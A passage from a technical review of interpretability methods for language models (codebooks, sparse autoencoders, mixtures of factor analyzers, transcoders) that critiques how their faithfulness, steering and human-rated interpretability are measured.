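| Qwen | 61 / 73 | 58 / 59 | 75 / 80 |

The full version had the larger effect in seven of nine settings, and its codes were less similar to one another in eight. Garg and colleagues conclude that the extra input helps because it can carry low-level detail, leaving the codebook free for distinct concepts. Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the codes describe how one layer turns into another. When BERT's codes had to carry all the information without the extra input, removing them lowered accuracy by only 7 points on films, 2 on toxicity and less than 1 on news.

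Neither measure in this comparison shows how well the two versions predict the higher layer. A simple test would be to shuffle the codes in the full version and see how much its prediction error increases. If the error barely changed, the decoder would be getting most of its information from the unquantized activations.

### Ratings by language models and people

Four language models rated how well each method's concepts supported the original model's predictions, on a scale from 1 to 3. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the one-layer VQ-VAE 1.82, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68. CLVQ-VAE won 66.7 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons with another method, which is the figure the paper's abstract gives for how often it came first. The other three methods each won 44.4 per cent.

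CLVQ-VAE came first overall in fewer than half of the settings, based on its mean reciprocal rank of 0.611. This score averages 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and 1/4 for a fourth, so coming first in two thirds of the settings would give at least 0.75. The judges agreed strongly on toxicity (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1) but much less on news (0.23).

In the human test, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews. Each cloud showed words that shared a code or cluster with the most influential word in the sentence. The participants did not see the sentence and guessed whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. They were right 78 per cent of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54 per cent with clustering; random guessing would give about 50 per cent. They were also more confident with CLVQ-VAE (8.4 out of 10, against 6.0) and agreed with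 each other more (Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, against 0.59).

People who saw the same cloud usually gave the same answer, so the 266 guesses for each method are weaker evidence than 266 independent guesses would be. The difference of 24 percentage points equals between four and five of the 19 sentences. The high agreement also means that the errors with CLVQ-VAE were concentrated in about four sentences, where most participants confidently misread the model. The test did not include the one-layer VQ-VAE or the SAEs, so the advantage could come from vector quantization in general.

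A word cloud can suggest why a model made a mistake. For example, RoBERTa classified a favourable review as negative. The review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of a famous role, and the word cloud included "fake", "parody" and "ripped", which suggests that the model treated imitation as a criticism.

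## Regions with local directions, and concepts that vary by degree

Many concepts, such as dates, temperatures and the number of characters in a line of text, vary by degree. A network may represent this kind of concept as a position along a curve in activation space. A codebook has to cut the curve into pieces, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may spread it over many latents. Another option is to divide the space into regions and give each region a few directions of its own.

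To compare these options, suppose activations lie evenly around a circle according to the time of day. Ten codes, each the mean of a tenth of the circle, leave only 3.2 per cent of the variance unexplained, but all times within a 2.4-hour stretch get the same code. An SAE can reproduce the circle exactly using four latents that point right, up, left and down, with at most two active at once. No latent then stands for a time of day, because the time depends on the ratio between two latents' strengths. Three regions with one straight direction each leave 2.3 per cent unexplained, which is less than the ten codes leave, and ten such regions leave 0.02 per cent.

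### A count that lies on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to track the number of characters since the last line break. The test texts were ordinary prose, with maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters.

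In a dictionary of 10 million latents, trained with a method related to the SAE, ten latents responded to the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlapped, so two latents were active for most counts. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95 per cent of their variance. Blending neighbouring latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks. A codebook would keep only the strongest latent, reducing the 150 positions on the curve to ten.

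A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). A good linear fit therefore doesn't show that a network stores a quantity along a straight line.

Two experiments showed that the model uses the curve. In the first, removing the curve's subspace harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In the second, the model had written 42 characters of a 50-character line and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited only six dimensions.

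They give two reasons why a curve suits this task better than a line. On a line, 150 counts would either lie too close together to tell apart or require some very long vectors. A curve also lets the model compare two quantities by rotation. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. With one number for each quantity, the head could only multiply them, and the product would rise steadily, so it would not indicate when they are nearly equal.

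The latents and the curve describe the same representation, but the curve makes the rotation much easier to see. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with many separate latents a "complexity tax". But they needed the latents to find the curve. They had first tried using probes alone and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They could also label every position in this task, which researchers can't do for a concept without a known scale.

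T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, three directions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance between the average activations for different positions. The curve was much less clear in GPT-2, which also predicted only 12 to 20 per cent of line breaks correctly. SAE latents in Llama and Gemma again responded to limited ranges of positions, but their automatically generated descriptions often only partly matched this role.

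### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined this for other concepts. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface along which a concept varies. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point, with no more latents than the manifold has dimensions.
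- **Shattering:** different latents cover different stretches, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents share the work, and no small group is enough.

The first experiment used artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the shapes when about four latents were active at a time. The shapes shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were.

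They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with sparsity settings of 64, 128 and 256, and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The score kept rising well after there were more latents than dimensions, which indicates dilution. Some of this dilution is unavoidable because an SAE's strengths can't be negative. Two latents can reach only a wedge of a plane, so a circle around zero needs more than two.

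The latents that represent years show that a graded quantity can also have discrete parts. Some were active for years ending in the same digit, while others carried information about the decade. For days of the week, individual latents responded mainly to particular days. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly. But no day lies between them, so this shows how the model responds to intermediate points, not that it ever produces them.

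Several sets of latents may cover the same curve equally well, which could help explain why SAEs trained from different random starting points often disagree. Researchers would then also have to find out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was on or off, then estimated which pairs tended to occur together or exclude each other, after allowing for how common each latent was and for the influence of the others. This grouped the latents for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed an unexpected group for measurement uncertainty in science. Grouping latents by comparing their directions worked poorly, because latents for different parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared the grouping methods on only nine latents from three concepts, and they regard grouping after training as a workaround.

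### Mixtures of factor analyzers

*From Directions to Regions* builds the groups into the method. It uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that combines clustering with a few directions of variation inside each cluster. It is a probabilistic relative of clustering plus local PCA. An activation x in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centroid, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z holds the activation's position along them. The term ε is noise, independent in each coordinate. The model assumes that z follows a standard normal distribution and that the noise has variances Ψ, which all regions share. Activations in region k then have the covariance

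Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

and the probability density of all activations is

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, C_K)

where N is the normal density and πₖ is the share of activations that come from region k.

Training starts with k-means centroids, equal shares and random local directions. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters together to make the training activations as probable as possible. Starting from random centroids took longer and gave a worse fit.

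Assignment is soft. Each region gets a weight, called its responsibility, equal to the probability that the activation came from it:

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x)

The best estimate of the position within region k is

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

The reconstruction is the sum of μₖ + Wₖẑₖ over all regions, weighted by Rₖ(x). When one region has nearly all the weight, the reconstruction is approximately that region's centroid, μₖ, plus an offset, Wₖẑₖ.

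If two equally common regions have centroids (4, 0) and (2, 2), the centroid nearest to the activation (3, 1.2) is (2, 2), at a squared distance of 1.64. But if the region at (4, 0) varies along (−1, 1), the region at (2, 2) varies along (1, 1), and the noise variance is 0.25 in each coordinate, the region at (4, 0) gets 94 per cent of the responsibility. This is because the activation's offset from (4, 0) lies almost exactly along that region's direction. The estimate of z for that region is 0.98, which gives the reconstruction (3.02, 0.98) and a squared error of 0.05.

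### Training and reconstruction

The study fitted twelve mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, to two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It gave each region ten local directions and trained each mixture on 100 million activations from the Pile. Identifying one of 32,000 regions takes 15 bits, and storing an offset along each of the ten directions at 8 bits adds 80. The total is 95 bits, compared with the 586 bits calculated earlier for an SAE that uses 32 of 16,384 latents.

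The table shows mean squared error on Wikipedia text. The errors are comparable only within a row, because activations differ in size between layers.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
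| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The local directions clearly reduce error, since k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of regions. *From Directions to Regions* states that SAEs had the lowest error in every setting, but in its figures the largest MFA had lower error than the SAE in two of the four layers. The result for Llama's layer 8 is suspicious, because even k-means with 1,000 centroids had less than a third of the SAE's error. The SAE may not have suited the activations in that test.

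### Broad and narrow regions

Some regions were narrow, covering a single word in different contexts, such as "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as films or emotions. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number increased, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000. In both models, local directions in narrow regions more often tracked form, such as capital letters and punctuation, while those in broad regions more often tracked meaning.

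In the region for film genres, moving towards the centroid made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "comedy" more likely. One local direction did the same for words about fantasy, another for words about television series, and a third for words about detectives and spies. These directions separate subtopics, and few of the examples involve quantities that vary by degree. The method could use a chain of regions to follow a curve, such as the one that represents character count, but its benchmarks don't test this.

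A language model assigned the labels after being tested against human annotators. In a sample of 29 regions, the annotators agreed perfectly on whether each region was broad or narrow. They agreed much less on whether a local direction reflected meaning or form (average Cohen's kappa of 0.29), so the findings about directions are less certain.

### Where the 75 per cent figure comes from

*From Directions to Regions* reports that, on average, 75 per cent of active SAE latents were not directly interpretable from the context. The study took 50 activations from the Pile and listed the active latents with their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. A language model then judged whether each description was relevant to the token in its context. On 100 examples, its judgements agreed fairly well with those of graduate students (kappa = 0.61).

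The 75 per cent figure measures how often an existing description seemed relevant. A latent can fail because it has no clear meaning or because its description is wrong or incomplete. The position latents that T-Tech examined could fail for the second reason, even though their activity follows a clear pattern. Weakly active latents count as much as strongly active ones.

A second score weights each part of the reconstruction by its length. By this measure, 96 per cent of the MFA description was interpretable, compared with 29 per cent of the SAE description. But the tests differed. For MFA offsets, people judged whether an activation and its nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that was absent or weaker among the farthest points. This checks whether the offset groups similar activations, without requiring a description written in advance. An MFA centroid also includes whatever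 all activations have in common, which can make it long and give it most of the weight. MFA descriptions have far fewer parts to read, but the two percentages don't show how much clearer each part is.

### Localization

The localization tests measure whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a particular piece of information, so that changing that part changes the model's answer. The information is a place's continent, country or language in the RAVEL tasks, and the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question in the MCQA task. For MFA and SAEs, desiderata-based masking (DBM) used labelled examples to choose the relevant components. The table also shows DBM without either decomposition, and DAS, which learns its own directions from labels. Scores are accuracy in per cent.

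| Model and task | SAE | MFA | DBM alone | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
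| Llama, MCQA | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, DBM alone on five, and DAS on two. For this comparison, the study fitted new mixtures with 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training data instead of using the large, general mixtures described above. The SAEs were general-purpose, so MFA had an advantage unrelated to its geometry.

A single factor analyzer, which has one set of directions for the whole space, matched MFA on RAVEL but scored far below it on MCQA, at about 35 per cent for both models. Using only the centroids in Gemma had little effect on the RAVEL scores but reduced the MCQA score from 80 to 39 per cent. Both the regions and the offsets were therefore necessary for MCQA, while either a single set of directions or the centroids alone was enough for RAVEL.

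### Steering

To steer with MFA, the researcher moves an activation part of the way towards a centroid μ:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

With α = 0.5, the new activation is halfway between the original and the centroid. The steered model continued the words "I think that" at 15 settings of the steering strength. A language model scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and how fluent they were, and the study used the score from the best setting for each region or latent.

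MFA's median score was about twice that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, although MFA did relatively poorly in Llama's layer 8. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, did better than MFA and SAEs. MFA text expressed concepts more strongly than SAE text but was somewhat less fluent on Gemma (0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.97 to 1.00).

The advantage depends on moving the activation towards a centroid rather than adding the centroid to it. In a preliminary test on one Gemma layer, moving towards centroids scored 0.24 on average, adding them scored 0.12, and adding SAE directions scored 0.20. All three scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. They also depend on the descriptions, since a steered text can match its concept only if the description is accurate. Using more regions did not consistently improve the scores.

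### Offsets without a shared vocabulary

As with clustering plus local PCA, a direction learned in one region has no counterpart in other regions. An MFA with 32,000 regions has 320,000 local directions, and a researcher who wanted to change sentiment everywhere would have to find a sentiment direction separately in each region.

Even within a region, the individual directions are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves leaves the covariance, and therefore the model's fit to the data, unchanged. Only the subspace they span is fixed, so *From Directions to Regions* interprets offsets as a whole and treats its examples of single directions as illustrations.

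A concept may also span many regions. For instance, separate regions covered happiness and surprise, and together with their neighbours they formed a broader group for emotions. A language model compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours and found a shared theme with at least one neighbour in 61 per cent of cases, at least two in 36 per cent and all three in 20 per cent. Distance is therefore only a partial guide to which regions belong to the same concept. The method also fits new activations poorly where the training data had few examples, because it must assign them to existing regions.

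### Position as a set of on-off states

A codebook loses less information if the network itself uses discrete states. Miao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2026) that Dora-VAE, a model that compresses and reconstructs 3D objects, uses such states. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on its representations of 53,000 objects, with about eight latents active for each vector. Many latents were active in separate stripes along an axis, even though three continuous numbers would be enough to give a point's position.

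They then removed latents gradually, in 848,000 tests. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, rose quickly around a threshold and then levelled off. Parts of an object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across the space. These steps were sharpest for latents with a large effect on the reconstruction and less clear for others.

The stripes are weak evidence for discrete states, because SAEs also divide continuous curves into ranges, as they did with the character count. Dora-VAE also receives positionally encoded input points, and this encoding may itself produce repeating patterns. The sudden changes during removal are better evidence, though they show how the decoder responds to altered vectors, not whether the original vectors fall into separate groups. Miao and colleagues studied only one model and call for tests on others.

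### Stable regions in language models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for discrete states in how language models respond to changes in their activations. They took the activations of two prompts after the first layer, moved from one to the other in 50 steps and measured how much the model's final activation changed. For unrelated prompts, the final activation barely changed at first, then jumped and levelled off. The jump became sharper with training and in larger models, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

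In a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed steadily between the activations for similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", unlike for dissimilar prompts. This fits the picture of regions with internal variation, since replacing both activations with one code would remove a difference that affects the output. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, possibly because those models separate even similar prompts more sharply.

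In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated one activation towards another while keeping its length fixed, and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. Between two activations from real text, the output changed slowly near each end and quickly in between, as if each activation lay in its own basin. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier between two activations distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

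Averages and correlations alone therefore don't fully describe how real activations are arranged. The basins also affect the model's behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at just one token into a basin associated with refusal made the model refuse a harmless request. When Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the steering strength so that each activation landed in the basin for Chinese, the model produced 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength.

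This is better evidence for regions than for a short codebook. If two randomly chosen activations usually lie in different basins, there must be many basins. Random pairs are also mostly unrelated, so we can infer little from the result about neighbouring values such as counts of 41 and 42. The borders also depend partly on the researcher's choices. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) defines a basin by how much the output may change before it counts as different, so a stricter tolerance can divide one region into several.

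Some representations combine a continuous scale with sharp borders. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the activations for different numbers in six language models. The distance between two numbers' activations grew with the difference between their logarithms, with an extra gap at 10 and at 100, where the number of digits changes. There was no such gap between cold and hot temperatures. A codebook could therefore place borders at 10 and 100, where the models already have them, but a border between "cold" and "hot" would be arbitrary.

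## Testing whether a discrete description is faithful

To test whether a discrete description matches what a network uses, researchers replace the real activations with reconstructions, or remove or add a code's direction, and measure the change in the output. They also ask people and language models what a code means. These tests support different claims, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

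### Splicing and loss recovered

In a splicing test, the researcher replaces an activation with its reconstruction and runs the rest of the network. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* (2026) treats the spliced model as a proxy for the original. The usual score is

loss recovered = (loss with the layer removed − spliced loss) / (loss with the layer removed − normal loss)

Removing a layer here means setting its activations to zero. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the layer removed is 10, and the spliced loss is 3.2. The score is then (10 − 3.2)/(10 − 3.0), or 97 per cent.

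A high score relative to zeroing a layer's activations is less impressive than it sounds, because zeroing them nearly destroys the model. A loss increase of 0.2 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 18 per cent. In the Codebook Features experiments on Wikipedia, the losses of the ordinary Pythia models with 410 and 160 million parameters differed by 0.31. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of model size, an increase of 0.2 is like replacing the larger model with one a little over half its size.

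The score also depends on the baseline. If the researcher had replaced the layer's activations with their average and got a loss of 5, the same reconstruction would have recovered only 90 per cent. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives the plain loss increase beside loss recovered, along with the KL divergence, which measures how much all the predicted probabilities have changed:

KL = the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p/q)

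Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the spliced model's. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and splicing swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. The loss stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

Even if replacing a network's activations with their reconstructions leaves its output unchanged, this doesn't show which directions the network uses. Delisle and Tan proved that when activations lie along a single line, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them exactly, and two of these SAEs can have almost perpendicular directions.

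Splicing tests the whole reconstruction, but researchers usually want to know what individual latents do. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B and tried to explain the joint effect of several latents by combining their separate effects. Across three behaviours, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with how often the explanation had the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.01). A direct measure of how badly the separate effects combined was more strongly correlated with these sign errors (0.27 to 0.43).

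### What reconstructions leave out

Reconstruction errors could be harmless noise, or they could contain information that the network needs. In early tests on GPT-2, SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction did, which suggested that the errors were worse than noise. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed this result on 2 million tokens but found that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but a uniformly random direction weights them all equally, including many that the network may barely respond to.

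An improved baseline generates two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then moves the original activation along the difference between them. In layer 6, this changed the predictions about as much as an SAE error of the same size, though the match was less close in some other layers. SAE errors are therefore roughly as harmful as realistic random errors of the same size. A method that kept what the network uses and dropped the rest should do less harm.

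SAE reconstruction errors also have structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict them from the original activations with linear formulas. If an SAE always halved the second coordinate, for example, its error on (3, 0.5) would be (0, 0.25), and a linear formula could predict it exactly. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, such formulas explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in their squared length. SAEs therefore miss some parts of activation space systematically. The tokens that smaller SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the ones that larger SAEs reconstruct poorly too.

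The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, probably because larger SAEs learned features that smaller ones had missed. In the middle layers, the remaining part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the remaining part left more variance unexplained (59 per cent, compared with 54) and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A better search procedure for choosing latents hardly reduced the remaining part. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so we can't dismiss the remaining part as noise.

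The size of an error doesn't determine how much it harms the output, as the first example of faithfulness showed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions with the same squared error and L0 can preserve different information.

### Training on the output

If the goal is to preserve the model's output, one can train the SAE directly for that. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) froze GPT-2, inserted an SAE and trained it to minimise the KL divergence between the original predictions and those made with the SAE in place, plus a sparsity penalty. The table compares three SAEs in layer 6.

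| Trained to match | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output reduced L0 by 60 per cent at almost the same loss. Ordinary SAEs evidently use many latents for details that matter little for prediction. But the second SAE was much less accurate at reproducing the activations in later layers, so the model may have reached similar predictions by a different computation. The third SAE avoids much of this problem because its training also penalises differences in later layers. Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

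Most of this benefit may come from a simple correction. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and used the language model's output only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20 to 50 per cent of the loss gap, and in most settings it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data. Small adapters added to the SAE or the language model also helped, but combining them with fine-tuning gave little further improvement. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an easily corrected error. On other tests, some of the fine-tuned SAEs' scores rose and others fell. A better splicing score therefore doesn't guarantee better latents, especially when the SAE was trained on almost the same measure.

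### Transcoders and circuit tracing

SAEs describe activations at particular points in a network, but not how one set of latents produces the next. An MLP between two SAEs mixes the latents through its nonlinear neurons. Transcoders avoid this problem by standing in for the MLP itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

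ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(1) contains the strengths of the latents that read from layer 1, W(1→ℓ) contains the directions they write to layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output.

Replacing every MLP in this way gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents, the replacement for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement model often fails when used by itself, partly because errors build up from layer to layer.

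Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It keeps the attention patterns from the original run and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the original MLP output. If the true value is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term adds 0.8. The local model's output matches the original exactly because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

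With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one latent on another is the first latent's strength multiplied by a weight. Ameisen and colleagues use these influences to draw a graph of the computation. In one example, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" from its first letter, N. The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote the right letters, and from there to "DAG". It doesn't show why attention moved information from those words. Removing the least influential parts makes graphs about ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour they explain by about 20 per cent.

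To check a graph, the researcher changes the original model's activations along a latent's direction and compares the effects with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues found broad agreement, with some deviations. Such agreement is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, but it covers only the steps the researcher thinks to test.

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave steps out. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this with a hand-built network that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares each pair. For example, the neuron ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and otherwise 0. The second layer adds up the four first-layer neurons and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

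A cross-layer transcoder reproduced all 16 cases perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. The resulting graph therefore shows one step, although the network takes two. The training objective encourages such shortcuts because writing from an active latent to further layers adds little to the loss, while activating another latent increases the sparsity penalty.

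The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2, most of the influence on the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. One commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy experiment did not test. Another commenter tried a suggested fix, penalising the written directions layer by layer, and saw little change in how active latents were distributed.

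Other work could reduce the error terms. Karvonen suggests that brief fine-tuning would do this and so help circuit analysis. Engels and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions of earlier components could predict only 6 to 10 per cent of an SAE's error.

### Removing a direction

Garg and colleagues compared CLVQ-VAE and clustering with SAEs using ablation tests that did not treat the methods equally. They removed one direction for a code or centroid, but for an SAE they removed the subspace spanned by the encoder rows of its ten strongest latents.

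The effect of removing directions depends on how much of the activation lies along them as well as on how many are removed, so removing ten SAE directions does not necessarily have a larger effect than removing one centroid. For example, removing the direction of the code (4, 0) from the activation (3, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5) and takes away 97 per cent of the activation's squared length. Removing a latent with the direction (0, 1) leaves (3, 0) and takes away only 3 per cent. A centroid also contains whatever all activations have in common, while an SAE can put this shared part in its constant offset. A larger effect from removing a centroid may therefore reflect how much was removed rather than how well the centroid captures a concept.

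Using encoder rows causes another problem, because the direction that detects a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (1, 1). The encoder row for A could be (1, −1), which is orthogonal to B. The activation (2, 0) contains only A, but projecting out the encoder row leaves (1, 1), which is the direction of B. Projecting out the decoder direction (1, 0) would leave nothing. Garg and colleagues chose encoder rows because the cross-layer SAE's decoder writes to a different layer. That reason doesn't apply to their one-layer SAE, which they tested the same way.

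The number of directions removed matters in some models. For BERT on film reviews, removing one, five and ten directions of the cross-layer SAE lowered the probe's accuracy to 69, 50 and 47 per cent respectively. For LLaMA, accuracy stayed at 91 per cent in all three cases.

As in the LACOAT test, a uniformly random direction is too weak a control. In 768 dimensions, removing one takes away on average only 0.13 per cent of an activation's squared length, and doing so changed the probe's accuracy by less than a percentage point in ten of the twelve settings. A fair control should remove as many directions as the real test and the same share of the activation's length, using directions along which real activations vary. Setting the removed component to its average value instead of zero would also help, since an activation without its usual shared part may be unlike anything the network normally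 processes.

### Steering

Steering tests whether adding a code produces the expected behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a requested concept. Prompting worked best, and SAE latents did worse than simple methods that learn a direction from labelled examples. In *From Directions to Regions*, centroids usually steered better than SAE latents, but prompting again beat both.

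These results measure usefulness, not faithfulness. Suppose a model's score for football words is 2u + v, where u and v are coordinates of an activation. If v is always zero in ordinary text, the model never uses it to represent football, but adding 10 to v still makes the model write about football. To show that the model uses a code, a researcher also has to show that the code is active in ordinary text about the topic and that removing it there changes the output.

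Steering experiments also need a realistic control. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of SAE latents that were inactive in the passage. This changed the predictions more than pushing along uniformly random directions, but compared with realistic random directions, some SAEs' latents had a larger effect and others a smaller one. Although SAEs trained on the output are meant to capture what matters for prediction, their latents were no more influential than those of ordinary SAEs.

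A code's effect can also depend on which other codes the researcher changes. In a steering test on exam questions, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* reports that adding up the effects of single latents left a residual of 0.64, where 0 would be a perfect fit. Including interactions between pairs of latents reduced the residual to 0.39. A list of what each latent does by itself is therefore a poor guide to what several do together.

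### Descriptions by people and language models

Automated interpretability scores depend on which passages the language model sees. In the version that Engels and colleagues used, the model described a latent using the passages where that latent was most active. The test of the description included 50 passages where the latent was inactive and seven from each tenth of its range of activity.

Testing the whole range of activation strengths matters because the strongest examples can make a latent look clearer than it is. The same problem arises for codes that have no activation strength if a researcher looks only at the activations nearest the centroid. Suppose a code covers 10,000 words, and the 2,000 nearest the centroid are about cooking. The 20 nearest examples would all be about cooking, while a random sample of 20 would contain about four that were. A researcher who saw only the nearest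 examples would label the code "cooking" and be wrong about most of its uses.

Scores also look better when the test contains about as many active as inactive passages. Suppose a description fits 90 per cent of active passages and 5 per cent of inactive ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 92.5 per cent. But if the latent is active in only one passage in 1,000, fewer than 2 per cent of the passages that fit the description would activate it.

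Readers may also judge whether a concept sounds plausible rather than whether the model used it. Garg and colleagues had language models rate concepts after telling them which class the model being explained had predicted. They told the raters to be flexible and to give a good rating if the general theme supported that class, so a code that merely restated the prediction could get a good rating. Among the ways they tested of initializing the codebook, ordinary k-means had the largest ablation effect in 7 of 12 settings, but the judges slightly preferred a version that clusters by angle.

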